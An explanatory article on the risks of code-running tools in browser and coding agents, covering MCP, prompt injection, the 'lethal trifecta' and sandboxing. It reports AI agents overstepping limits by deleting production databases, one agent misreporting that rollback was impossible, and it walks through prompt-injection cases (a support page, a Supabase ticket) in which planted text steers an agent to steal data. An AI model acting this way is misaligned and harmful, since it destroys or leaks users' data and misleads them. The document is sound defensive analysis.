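# Broad execution tools in browser and coding agents: risks, containment and labelling

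## What is a broad execution tool, and how does an agent come to call one?

A broad execution tool lets an AI agent run code that it writes. The code might be JavaScript for a web page, a database query, or a command for a computer's shell (the text interface through which people and programs control a machine). Agents that write software or operate a web browser commonly have such a tool because no designer can foresee every small operation the work requires. These tools are dangerous because they run whatever the agent sends. Language models sometimes follow instructions that a stranger has left in a web page or an email, and the tool will then run the stranger's code as well as the user's.

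### One turn of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands, because the model lists the steps and the person opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email. In an agent, a program takes over that role. It runs the model, checks its output for requests to do something, carries them out and reports the results to the model.

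One common way to build this link is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 and whose latest revision dates from 28 July 2026. In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls, and the server is the program that offers the tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a host, and the code editor Visual Studio Code can act as one. Despite its name, the server often runs on the user's own computer, alongside the host. A host can connect to several servers at once. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only the information it needs. A server therefore sees a call's arguments but usually cannot tell whether the user wanted the action.

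Before the model can call a tool, the host requests a list of tools from each server. Every entry has a name, normally a plain-language description, and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts and their types. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives the result to the model. The description is mainly there to help the model, and the Model Context Protocol schema compares it to a "hint". The specification's section on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a tool named get_weather as its running example. Its description is one line about getting current weather information for a location, and its schema has one required argument, a string containing a city name or zip code.

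Suppose the user now asks whether it is warm in New York. The model reads the question, the tool descriptions and the rest of the conversation, then produces a structured request to call get_weather with "New York" as the location. The host intercepts this request and sends it to the server that offers the tool. The server runs its own code to look up the weather and returns the text "72°F and partly cloudy". The host adds this text to the conversation and runs the model again, and the model either answers the user or proposes another call. The host also adds error messages to the conversation, so if the server rejects a date because it is in the past, the model can correct the date and try again.

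A task may take one such turn or hundreds. In each turn, the model chooses the tool and its arguments, which is why the specification calls tools "model-controlled". The maintainers recommend, but do not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, and they let each host decide how.

### Who decides the effect

The weather tool is a narrow tool, meaning that it does one fixed thing with limited arguments. Browser agents also have narrow tools. Playwright, a widely used program for controlling web browsers, comes with an MCP server that gives the model a text outline of the open page, with a short reference for each button, box and link. To press a button, the model calls browser_click with that button's reference. The tool's design fixes the action in advance, so the model chooses only what to click.

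The same server offers browser_evaluate, whose required argument is a JavaScript function. The tool's author decided that the function would run inside the open page, but left what it does to the caller. Such a tool, or a web address of a browser-control program that does the same job, is called an evaluate endpoint. Playwright's browser_run_code_unsafe is broader still, because it runs the caller's code in the server process, the program that drives the browser on the user's computer. In *Code Execution*, a page of Playwright's documentation, the developers give six examples of its use, including such different tasks as reading a counter on a to-do list, changing the location that the browser reports to websites, reading the total in a payment frame, and reading the clipboard. They also warn that the tool is equivalent to remote code execution (RCE), the ability of an outsider to run code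 of their choice on someone's computer.

So a tool is broad if its caller, rather than its author, decides what a call does. The input schema often doesn't show which of them decides. Besides the weather tool, the specification has an example named execute_sql, which sends queries to a database. Its query argument is a string, as is the city in get_weather, but one server looks up the city, while the other executes the query. Checking a call against the schema shows that the query is a string, but not whether it reads a table or deletes one.

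Broad execution tools come in three main families:

- **JavaScript tools** run code in a web page or in the program that controls the browser. Browser agents use them.
- **Shell tools** run commands on a computer, and coding agents depend on them heavily. The host may have such a tool built in, in which case no MCP server is involved.
- **Query tools** pass statements to a database. The sample statements in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* for BigQuery, the company's data warehouse, include deleting rows, dropping a table, dropping a whole dataset and training a regression model, all of them through the one tool execute_sql.

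The line between narrow and broad tools is less sharp than the definitions suggest. A click is a narrow action, but it can close an account. Still, a narrow tool limits the agent to what the website already offers anyone with a mouse. What a call to a broad tool can affect depends on where the code runs and with whose permissions.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

This matters mainly because the model can take instructions from text its user didn't write. The host gives it the user's request and the fetched web page as one sequence of text. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that models follow instructions wherever they find them and cannot reliably tell from the source which ones count. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting instructions in content the agent will read, so that the model will follow them.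 Willison coined the term some years earlier, after SQL injection, an older database attack that also relies on mixing trusted and untrusted text. He complains that people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into saying what it should not. Prompt injection targets a user who may only have asked for a summary, whereas a jailbreak may embarrass the company that made the model.

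The attack does not work every time, since a model can respond differently to the same text. But an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, and Willison regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security. He lists fourteen products that he had seen successfully attacked in this way between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. The list is evidence that the weakness was common, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and many of the models behind those products have since been replaced. In most cases, the vendors responded by closing the route by which the data could leave, which works even if the model still obeys planted text.

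That route is one part of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data:

1. access to private data;
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
3. a way to communicate with the outside that can carry the data away.

Untrusted content lets an attacker give the agent instructions, private data is what the attacker can steal, and the outside channel lets the agent send that data to the attacker. If any one of the three is removed, this kind of theft fails. Other harms may still be possible, because the trifecta covers only theft. For example, an agent that reads a planted instruction can drop a database table without using an outside channel.

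Willison worried mainly about people combining tools from different sources, which MCP makes easy. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) accepted the point in a blog post that March, and still held that models cannot reliably separate a user's instructions from an attacker's. They cited a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, an MCP server that read the calendar, and a tool that ran code on the local machine, and they called the code tool the "linchpin". They concluded that risk must be judged across the whole session, because the safety of an email search tool depends on what else the agent can call.

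This is right for narrow tools, but a single broad tool can supply more than one part of the trifecta. Unless something outside the model limits it, a shell tool can supply two parts by reading a private file and sending its contents over the network, in one command or two. It may also supply the third by fetching a document that an attacker wrote and returning the text to the model. An evaluate endpoint can do much the same in a page where the user has logged in. With broad tools, the number of tools an agent has is therefore a poor guide to how many of the three capabilities it has.

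### The four annotations

When a host receives a list of tools, it has to decide how carefully to treat each one. To help with this, the March 2025 revision of MCP introduced annotations, which a server attaches to a tool to describe its behaviour. Besides a display title, there are four true-or-false annotations, each with a default that applies when the server omits it.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
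|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes; when false, it only adds | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with an open set of outside entities, as a web search does | true |

The second and third flags apply only to tools that are not read-only. The defaults are pessimistic. An unlabelled tool counts as one that changes things, perhaps destructively, that may do further damage if called again, and that interacts with the outside world. A host could reasonably ask the user before every call to such a tool, and skip the question for a tool with readOnlyHint set to true, if there is reason to trust the server that set the flag.

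None of the four flags indicates that a tool takes code as its argument. An unlabelled weather tool and an unlabelled query tool are therefore assumed to be equally risky by default, even though the weather tool can do no worse than return a wrong forecast.

### One page, two tools

An employee logged in to a customer-support site asks a browser agent to summarise the page on screen. The page shows a complaint from an outsider and the contact details of several customers. The complaint includes an instruction, addressed to any AI that reads it, to collect the customers' details and send them to an address outside the company. The host passes the page to the model as text, and the model reads the employee's request and the outsider's instruction in the same sequence. The model may well ignore the outsider's instruction, but in this example it follows it.

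In the first case the only tool the agent has is browser_click. The model can propose a click on some element of the page, and the single thing it can specify is which element. There is no argument in which to put a customer's phone number. It could still do harm, for instance by pressing a button that closes the complaint, or by following a link that the outsider placed there. But the outsider wrote the address in that link beforehand, without knowing the details, and a click cannot add them. The theft fails at the third part of the trifecta, whatever the model was persuaded to attempt. (The protection is thinner than it looks. If the agent also had a tool for typing into forms, which most browser agents do, it would have somewhere to put the phone number.)

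In the second case, the agent also has browser_evaluate. The model proposes a call whose argument is a function that gathers the details from the page and sends them to the outsider's address. The host checks that the tool exists and that the argument is a string, as the schema requires. If it does not ask the employee for approval, it then forwards the call. The server runs the function inside the page, with the employee's login. Unless the browser or the network blocks the outgoing request, the details leave the company. The function's return value goes back to the model as text, the model takes its next turn, and the employee receives the summary.

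## What can a single call do in a web page, a shell or a database?

In the support-page example, the outsider's function ran in a page where the employee had already logged in. The website answered its requests as if the employee had made them, so the function didn't need the employee's password. Code run through other broad execution tools also gets its permissions from the place where it runs, which may be a logged-in page, a user account on a computer or a database connection. Usually someone granted those permissions earlier for another purpose.

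### In an open web page

Code sent to browser_evaluate runs inside the open web page, in what is called the page context, with the same privileges as the website's own scripts. It can read the whole page, including parts the user has not scrolled to and text already typed into a form. It can also read the storage that the browser keeps for the site's scripts, where sites put drafts, settings and sometimes the user's login token. It can send requests to the site, and the browser attaches the user's login cookies to them.

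Many websites load most of their data through these requests, so a script can request anything the site would show this user on any of its pages, not just what is on the screen. The support page in the example showed only some of the customers, but a function running in it could request data on any others the employee's account may see. If the account allows it, the function could also change or delete records. It could do all of this without using the page's buttons.

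Two long-standing browser protections still apply. One is the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin from reading another origin's data unless the other site permits it. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. Code in the support page therefore can't read the employee's webmail in the next tab. But the policy restricts reading far more than sending. A script can still send many kinds of request to a foreign server, and it can steal data this way without reading the server's reply.

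The other protection is HttpOnly, a flag a website can set on a cookie to hide it from scripts. If the login cookie has this flag, planted code cannot send it to an attacker, who might otherwise use the account from another computer for weeks. The browser still attaches the cookie to requests, though, so the code can act as the user while the page is open. The flag also does not protect a login token that the site keeps in storage scripts can read.

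OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, also has an evaluate endpoint. OpenClaw's *Browser control API* warns that prompt injection can steer it, and that the browser profile (the cookies and other data a browser keeps for its user) may contain logged-in sessions. The warning also covers a command that waits until a page is ready, because the caller can write the condition as a JavaScript function. Someone skimming a list of tools could easily mistake this command for a narrow tool.

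The browser profile determines which logins the code inherits. By default, Playwright's MCP server keeps cookies and login state between sessions, with a separate profile for each project. An isolated mode starts every session fresh, while a browser extension connects the server to the tabs the user already has open. A call to browser_evaluate might therefore run in a public page or in the user's online bank.

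### Playwright's two JavaScript tools

Both browser_evaluate and browser_run_code_unsafe take a JavaScript function, but the second can do far more because it runs the function in Playwright's server instead of in the web page. JavaScript has no built-in way to open a file or start a program, so whatever runs the code has to supply one. A browser supplies functions for working with web pages and withholds most others, because it runs strangers' code on every site its user visits. Playwright's server runs on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript directly on a computer, which provides access to files, the network and other programs, normally with all the rights of the user who started it.

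| | browser_evaluate | browser_run_code_unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | In the open page | In the server process, on the user's computer |
| Contents and storage of the open page | Yes | Yes |
| Cookies with the HttpOnly flag | Cannot read them | Can read them |
| Data of other websites open in the same browser | Only if those sites permit it | Yes |
| The user's files and programs | No, though the tool can save its result to a file | Yes |

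Even within the browser, Playwright code can do more than a web page's own scripts, as two examples in its documentation show. One reads the total in a payment frame. Shops usually embed such frames from a payment company's website, and the same-origin policy then stops the shop's own scripts from reading them. Playwright can read the frame because it controls the browser from outside, where the policy does not apply. The other example reads the clipboard. A web page normally needs the user's permission for this, but the example's code grants the permission itself. Playwright needs both abilities because its developers built it for testing websites, and an automated test has to do such things with nobody at the keyboard. An agent, however, gets the same control over a browser that may be logged in to the user's real accounts.

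The function formally receives only one argument, an object representing the page, but this is a weak form of confinement. Node.js has a module that runs code in a separate context with its own global variables, but Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns that the module "is not a security mechanism" and is unfit for untrusted code. Playwright's developers don't claim to confine the function. They warn about remote code execution, have since put the word "unsafe" in the tool's name, and advise people to enable it only for trusted MCP clients. Even a trusted client, though, may forward a function that came from text planted in a web page.

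In a risk assessment, browser_run_code_unsafe therefore belongs with the shell tools, although its wider reach does not always make it more dangerous than a script confined to the page. Such a script may be able to delete a company's servers if the page is a cloud provider's control panel, while code in the server process on a newly installed machine may have access to nothing worth stealing.

### In a shell

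An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the account that started it, whether a person or a model wrote the command. If a coding agent runs under a developer's account without further limits, its shell tool can read, change and delete whatever the developer can, including family photographs and other clients' projects. It can run any installed program and connect to the internet, to machines on the office network, and to programs on the same computer that accept only local connections. Other users' files and system files usually stay out of reach unless the account has administrator rights that work without a password.

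Stored credentials extend a shell command's reach the most. Developers' computers often keep passwords and tokens in files so that programs can log in to code repositories, cloud providers and databases without asking each time. A shell command can also read these files and use them to access any outside service for which it finds a working credential.

A single request from a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Crane, gave his account a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, PocketOS was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment,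 a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway the deletion request. The volume held the production database, the live one that PocketOS's customers relied on. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored in the volume.

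Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could delete anything else. He blames Railway for giving every token full powers. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, contradicts him. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, down to one that works only in a single environment of a single project, but admits that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Crane is still partly right, because these tokens limit where a token works, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that any of them could have managed domains without also being able to delete volumes.

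On the Saturday after the deletion, customers came to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of these customers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When Crane wrote his account, Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all of PocketOS's data.

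Railway's system worked as designed. The request carried a valid token, and Abdelwahab explains that the API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions, processed it like a request from any automated script. A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API were immediate. Railway had documented this. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, an employee quotes the API documentation to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, and confirms that such deletions were immediate and permanent. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that API deletions now also had a 48-hour grace period.

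When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. The reply, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because a model writes such an answer afterwards and may be producing a plausible story. The request and the token are better evidence, and Railway confirms both.

A shell can also do harm without any outside service. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project. The report relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is weak evidence.

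### In a database

A program logs in to a database under a role, which determines what the program may do there. A role's permissions can range from reading certain tables to changing every row or deleting whole tables. When a query tool sends a statement, the database checks that the role permits it and then runs it, but cannot check whether it serves the user's purpose.

An ordinary web application may connect to its database under a powerful role, but it runs only the queries its developers wrote in advance. A customer who opens "my orders" triggers only the query for that customer's orders. An agent with a query tool can bypass the application and run any statement the role allows. Row-level security, a database feature that limits which rows a role can see, can restore some of the restriction if it applies to the agent's role.

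The best-known accident of this kind involved Replit, a company whose agent builds and runs software for its customers. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent on a project with a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted the database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version, but in posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked.

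Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit also began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad's description of an agent "in development" deleting production data suggests the main cause was that the agent could write to the live database while it was still building the software, a permission that the freeze did not remove.

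A year later, a newer model made a similar mistake. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, describes a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure and contents. The database was hosted by Supabase, which provides databases for web applications. The agent ran a command that compares versions of a database's structure. This command needs a scratch database, which it empties before use, and the agent gave it the address of the live one.

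The mistake reset all 22 tables. The site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the command rebuilt the structure from outdated files that did not include them. Backups and other sources restored much of the data. Antipov relies on the developer's Reddit post and gives no reply from Anthropic or Supabase, so the case is less certain than the other two database losses. The agent never wrote a statement to delete anything, so a person who saw a command for comparing structures might have approved it.

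### Theft through a support ticket

In the Lemkin, PocketOS and website cases, the model took a mistaken step in its own work, and its permissions allowed it. No attacker was involved. The security firm General Analysis demonstrated what an attacker could do with similar permissions.

In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison (2025) describes a company that keeps its customers' support messages in a Supabase database, together with a private table of access tokens for other services. A developer asks Cursor, which connects to the database through Supabase's MCP server, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, filed by an attacker, contains instructions to copy the private table into the ticket as a new message. If the model follows them, the attacker only has to open the ticket to read the tokens. The one MCP server supplies all three parts of the lethal trifecta,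 with the ticket as the outside channel.

The connection used a role named service_role, which, according to General Analysis, bypasses all row-level security. Supabase's reply that September, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), says that MCP does not bypass this protection but acknowledges that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. The two statements are consistent because the database's own rules exempted the role from row-level security, so the connection could read the company's tokens without MCP disabling any protection.

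Supabase also said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible with the default set-up of the time, but not that it had harmed anyone. Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with models that look for dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Its main advice was to keep agents away from production data altogether and give them a development database or anonymised records. The company admitted that many of its users don't work this way. People who build software mainly by instructing an AI often have no separate test environment and develop directly on the live database.

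Accidents and attacks need different remedies. Railway's grace period would have made the PocketOS deletion a minor problem, and separate databases would have protected Lemkin's records while the agent kept working on the software. Undo features and backups don't help after a theft, because the attacker keeps the copy. A read-only role can prevent deletions, but it still lets the agent read everything an attacker might want. Keeping real data out of the agent's reach helps in both cases, but it rules out some work people want agents to do, such as answering questions about real customers.

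### The other tools and keys in the session

Supabase's MCP server has a read-only mode that blocks all writes to the database. Willison notes that this removes one part of the trifecta in the support-ticket attack, because the model can no longer put the stolen tokens where the attacker can read them. Even so, he considers the remaining risk enormous, and Supabase still names prompt injection as its main concern in this mode. One reason is that the developer may also connect a browser tool or a shell with network access. The model can then read the tokens through the database and send them out through the other tool, even though the query tool and its role haven't changed.

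Supabase also has a setting that restricts its server to a single project. This similarly limits the damage, but it has the same weakness if a shell tool can read a file containing a key to the other projects.

The set of tools can also change while the agent works. Playwright's server supports WebMCP, an experimental feature that lets a web page offer its own tools to the agent that opens it. The page supplies the tools' names, descriptions and results, and the developers advise treating all three as untrusted. The browser_run_code_unsafe tool can load its code from a file in the project folder, so what a call does may depend on what another tool wrote there earlier.

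Credentials are harder to keep track of than tools, because they do not appear in the list that the host gives the model. Nobody at PocketOS connected a tool for deleting volumes, but the agent could run commands, and a token left on the disk gave it the access it needed to delete them. Similarly, an agent that controls a browser may be able to use an administrator's account that the user logged in to weeks ago and forgot about. Judging how dangerous a broad tool is requires knowing which files it can read and which accounts are open in the browser it controls.

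Railway now steers agents towards its own MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools, uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent may manage. Abdelwahab claims this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that can be true only of calls that go through this server. By his own account, the agent at PocketOS skipped the safeguards Railway had already built and called the API directly with a token it had found. An agent that has Railway's server, a shell and an old account-wide token on the disk could still do the same, although the 48-hour grace period would now give its user time to undo the deletion.

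## What would agents lose if they had only narrow tools?

Without a shell, the agent at PocketOS could not have sent its deletion request. The simplest remedy would be to give agents only narrow tools, but they would then do some jobs more slowly and at greater cost, and could not do others.

A table in Playwright's documentation matches eight common browser jobs to tools. Narrow tools cover clicking a button, filling in a form field and reading text. For checking computed styles (the fonts, colours and sizes the browser finally applies), the developers recommend browser_evaluate. The other four jobs are complex multi-step logic, permissions such as location, custom wait conditions, and work inside frames. For these, the developers recommend browser_run_code_unsafe, which they call equivalent to remote code execution.

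Three of those four look like gaps that additional narrow tools could fill. A tool can wait until a named element disappears, or read the text in a named frame, without taking code as an argument. Multi-step logic is harder to replace. For example, a user might ask an agent to open every order older than 90 days and note the customer if the tracking number is missing. No designer can supply a tool for every such combination of loops and conditions. An agent with narrow tools can still do the job, but the model has to decide on every step itself.

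### Why one script costs less than many calls

Model providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and a model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* described two ways tools fill this window. Most hosts load the definition of every tool before the model reads the user's request, and every result then passes through the model on its way to the next tool.

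In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to fetch a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce, a sales database. With direct calls, the first tool returns the transcript to the model, which must then write out the whole transcript as an argument for the second tool. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying mistakes. A script can instead keep the transcript in a variable and pass it to the second function, so the model writes a few lines and never reads the transcript. A script can also filter a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and show the model only five.

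In Anthropic's best-known example, loading tool definitions only when the agent needs them cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000, or by 98.7%. This is a worked example, not a benchmark result. Anthropic says the change also saves time and money, but it reports only token counts.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had published the same idea that September. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, argue that models write code better than they call tools because they have seen code from millions of real projects but only contrived examples of tool calls. They give no measurements. Carey, in a later Cloudflare post also titled *Code Mode*, counted the tokens needed to describe the company's API, which has over 2,500 endpoints, or separate operations. One tool per endpoint would take 1.17 million tokens, while two code tools, one for searching the API and one for using it, take about 1,000.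 By Carey's account, the definitions for the larger set alone would overflow the context window of the most advanced models, so the 99.9% reduction is relative to a design that nobody could have used.

Code can also make answers more reliable. In their survey *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that models are often good at proposing the steps of a calculation but unreliable at carrying them out. An agent that can run a program doesn't have to add up a column of figures by predicting text.

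### Independent tests

Outside researchers measured savings that were smaller than those in the vendors' examples but still large. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, gave three open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) the same 119 tasks, once with direct calls to 42 simulated tools and once with scripts that called those tools as functions. Scripts cut the tokens per task by 84% for Qwen, 70% for Gemma and 90% for Nemotron. With scripts, Qwen solved 99% of the tasks, up from 86%, and Nemotron solved 56%, up from 36%. Gemma's small gain could be chance. In a trial of ten tasks with 2,000 tools, direct calls failed every time because the tool definitions didn't fit into Qwen's context window, while scripts solved nine of the ten.

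The scripts needed good documentation, however. A model writes a script before it sees any results, so it has to know whether a function returns, say, a list or a single record. When Rai removed the notes on what functions return, Gemma's success rate fell to 66% and Nemotron's to 16%, both well below their rates with direct calls.

Rai also tested a remedy that needs no code. A small model first picked the few tools a task seemed to need, and the agent then called them directly. This cut token use by 38% to 52%, a little over half the saving from scripts, with no clear drop in tasks solved. Developers who don't allow code tools can therefore still get much of the saving. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the tools were simulated and the tasks came from 21 templates.

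*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared scripts with direct tool calls on 14 commercial models and 309 test questions. Eleven of the models did at least as well with scripts. The other three, all older OpenAI models, lost between 20 and 27 percentage points, mainly because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and their scripts crashed. Claude Sonnet 5 began to omit some direct calls when a task required a little over 70 at once, but with a script it made every call even when a task required 100. The functions in this test only returned their own arguments, so the results show that newer models can write the right calls in code, but not how well their scripts handle real data.

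Scripts work less well than direct tool calls when the next step depends on judgement. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on ten MCP servers and found that scripts used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns, with similar quality in most settings. Direct calls did better on tasks such as deciding which search results are relevant, because the model could read each result before choosing what to do next. With a script, the model has to write all the conditions in advance, and on some tasks involving three servers it left one out.

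Coding agents usually have a shell, so researchers have asked whether they need other tools. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) took away the dedicated file tools of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and left each with one tool that runs Python and shell commands. Pass rates stayed within three percentage points. In two of the four combinations of agent and task type, costs were 25% and 20% lower than with the cheapest alternative set of tools, and the differences in the other two could be chance. Willison (2025) writes in *Code execution with MCP*, his note on Anthropic's post, that he had stopped using MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries served him better. Yang and colleagues did not test a coding agent that has narrow tools and no shell.

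### Ark, a coding agent without a shell

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a coding agent with only narrow tools that Valente built for teaching and research. Ark copies the user's project into a temporary folder and works only on the copy. Its five tools let the model list files, read a file, search for text, run the project's tests, and finish by proposing a patch (a list of lines to change). The file tools reject any path outside the copy. The test tool runs pytest, a common testing program for Python, with a command the model cannot change. Ark checks that the patch is well formed, shows it to the user, and applies it only if the user approves.

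Ark, using a small commercial model, solved eight of ten maintenance tasks on a miniature online shop for less than 50 cents in total. Valente ran each task only once. In one failure, the patched program raised the wrong type of error. In the other, the model renamed a function but missed some of the places that used it. Ark's text search could have found those places, so neither failure clearly comes from the lack of a shell.

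These tasks cannot show how useful a shell is, though, because Valente deliberately kept databases, external frameworks and network connections out of them. In ordinary projects, Ark could not install a missing library, run the program to check that it works, query the version history, or write a throwaway script to reproduce a bug. It also couldn't test a project that needs any command other than pytest, which excludes most software not written in Python. Ark reads AGENTS.md, where projects often list their build and test commands, but it has no tool for running them. Some of its other limits, such as having no memory between runs, exist only to keep the program simple, and a designer could remove them without adding a broad tool.

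Ark is also less confined than its list of tools suggests. Its test tool takes no code as an argument, but pytest runs the project's own code, so after the user approves a patch, the next test run executes what the model wrote. That code runs with the user's permissions because Ark has no operating-system sandbox. If the user overlooks something harmful in the patch, neither the copied folder nor the fixed command will stop it.

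### Code that can call only listed functions

A middle course is to let the model write any code but run it in an interpreter where the code can affect the outside world only through permitted functions. Cloudflare's Code Mode works this way. As Varda and Pai describe it, the host turns the tools of the connected MCP servers into functions and gives the model a single tool that runs code. The code runs in an isolate, a small, separate JavaScript environment that starts in milliseconds and that the host can discard afterwards. The usual functions for connecting to the internet produce an error, and the isolate has no file system.

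When a script calls a listed function, the call goes back to the program that supervises the agent. That program holds the access tokens, adds the right one and forwards the call to the MCP server. The script never receives the token, so it can't leak it. It also can't search a disk for other tokens, which is how the agent at PocketOS found the one it used.

Rai's and Felendler's tests also used scripts that called listed tools from a separate environment. The savings came from letting the model combine tools in code, which didn't require access to the user's files or logins. The tests therefore support code tools in general, but offer little support for browser_run_code_unsafe or an unrestricted shell. Coding agents are a partial exception because their work includes installing libraries and starting programs.

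How well a restricted interpreter protects the user depends on which functions it lets scripts call. Cloudflare's server gives scripts one function that can send any request to the company's API, so the effective limit is the permissions the user approved when connecting. One function for reading private messages and another for sending email are enough for data theft. Scripts are also harder to check than direct calls. *DADL*, a 2026 proposal for describing large tool libraries to agents, points out that a host can inspect a direct call before it runs, whereas a script may combine permitted calls in an order nobody expected. The interpreter can still check each call as it happens.

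Felendler and colleagues conclude that running code gives attackers more ways in. In a small pilot with one model, Rai found that planted instructions succeeded in 9% of runs with scripts and 15% of runs with direct calls, a difference that could be due to chance. Rai wrote the attacks himself, and they covered only six tasks, so the pilot is weak evidence against Felendler's conclusion. Cloudflare still marks its Code Mode feature as experimental, and the documentation page recommends direct calls for simple tasks with a small, fixed set of tools.

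### Twenty prices under three designs

Suppose a user is logged in to a shop's website and wants the prices of twenty products. For illustration, assume that the text of each page takes 5,000 tokens and each line of the finished list takes 20.

With narrow tools, the model uses one call to open each of the twenty pages and another to read it, for a total of 40. With browser_run_code_unsafe, it needs two calls, one to look at a page and learn the layout, and one to send a script that visits all twenty pages and returns the list. The restricted interpreter also takes two calls, but its scripts can use only two functions, one that opens any of the twenty pages and one that reads the text of the open page.

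| | Narrow tools | Code in the server process | Code with two listed functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls (illustrative) | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Text the model reads (illustrative) | 100,000 tokens | 5,400 tokens | 5,400 tokens |
| What the agent can reach | Web pages, through their links and buttons | The user's files and programs, and every login in the browser | The text of the twenty pages |
| Worst outcome | An unwanted order, or a leak of something the model has read | Theft or deletion of anything the user's account can reach | Wrong or missing prices |

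The first figure for text understates how much the model reads with narrow tools, because the host passes the earlier pages to it again at each turn. Narrow tools also give an attacker more chances, because the model reads all twenty pages and any of them may contain planted instructions. With a script, it reads one page and whatever the script returns, which can be plain numbers. The unrestricted code tool makes planted text less likely to reach the model, but lets that text do far more damage if the model follows it.

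The restricted interpreter has the mildest worst outcome if the isolate contains the script and the two functions do only what they should, but somebody has to write those functions first. If the shop loads its prices late or shows them in a frame, and the reading function doesn't allow for this, the script will return twenty blanks. An agent with browser_run_code_unsafe could write its own wait condition and continue. If the user wants the same prices every week, a developer could instead build a narrow tool that collects them in one call.

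## How does a sandbox limit a shell command?

A coding agent usually needs more than a few predefined functions. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex therefore let the model write any command, but run it in a sandbox, which limits the files, network and processes the command can reach. The limit is enforced outside the model, so the operating system blocks a change to a file beyond the sandbox whether the attempt results from planted text or from the model's own mistake.

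### One command in Claude Code

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to run the tests of a project downloaded from the internet. The command looks harmless, but somebody has hidden code in a test file that looks for the developer's SSH key, a file used to log in to other computers, and sends it to a stranger's server. This attack is invented, but Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the limits that would apply to it (Bash is a widely used shell).

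The developer first has to turn the sandbox on. On a Mac, Claude Code then runs each command under Seatbelt, a restriction system built into macOS. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a small program that gives a command its own limited view of the computer. Programs can open files and connect to servers only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which now applies the sandbox's restrictions to each request. The tests still run almost as fast as before. Any programs they start, and any that those programs start, inherit the same restrictions, so the hidden lines can't avoid them by launching a second program.

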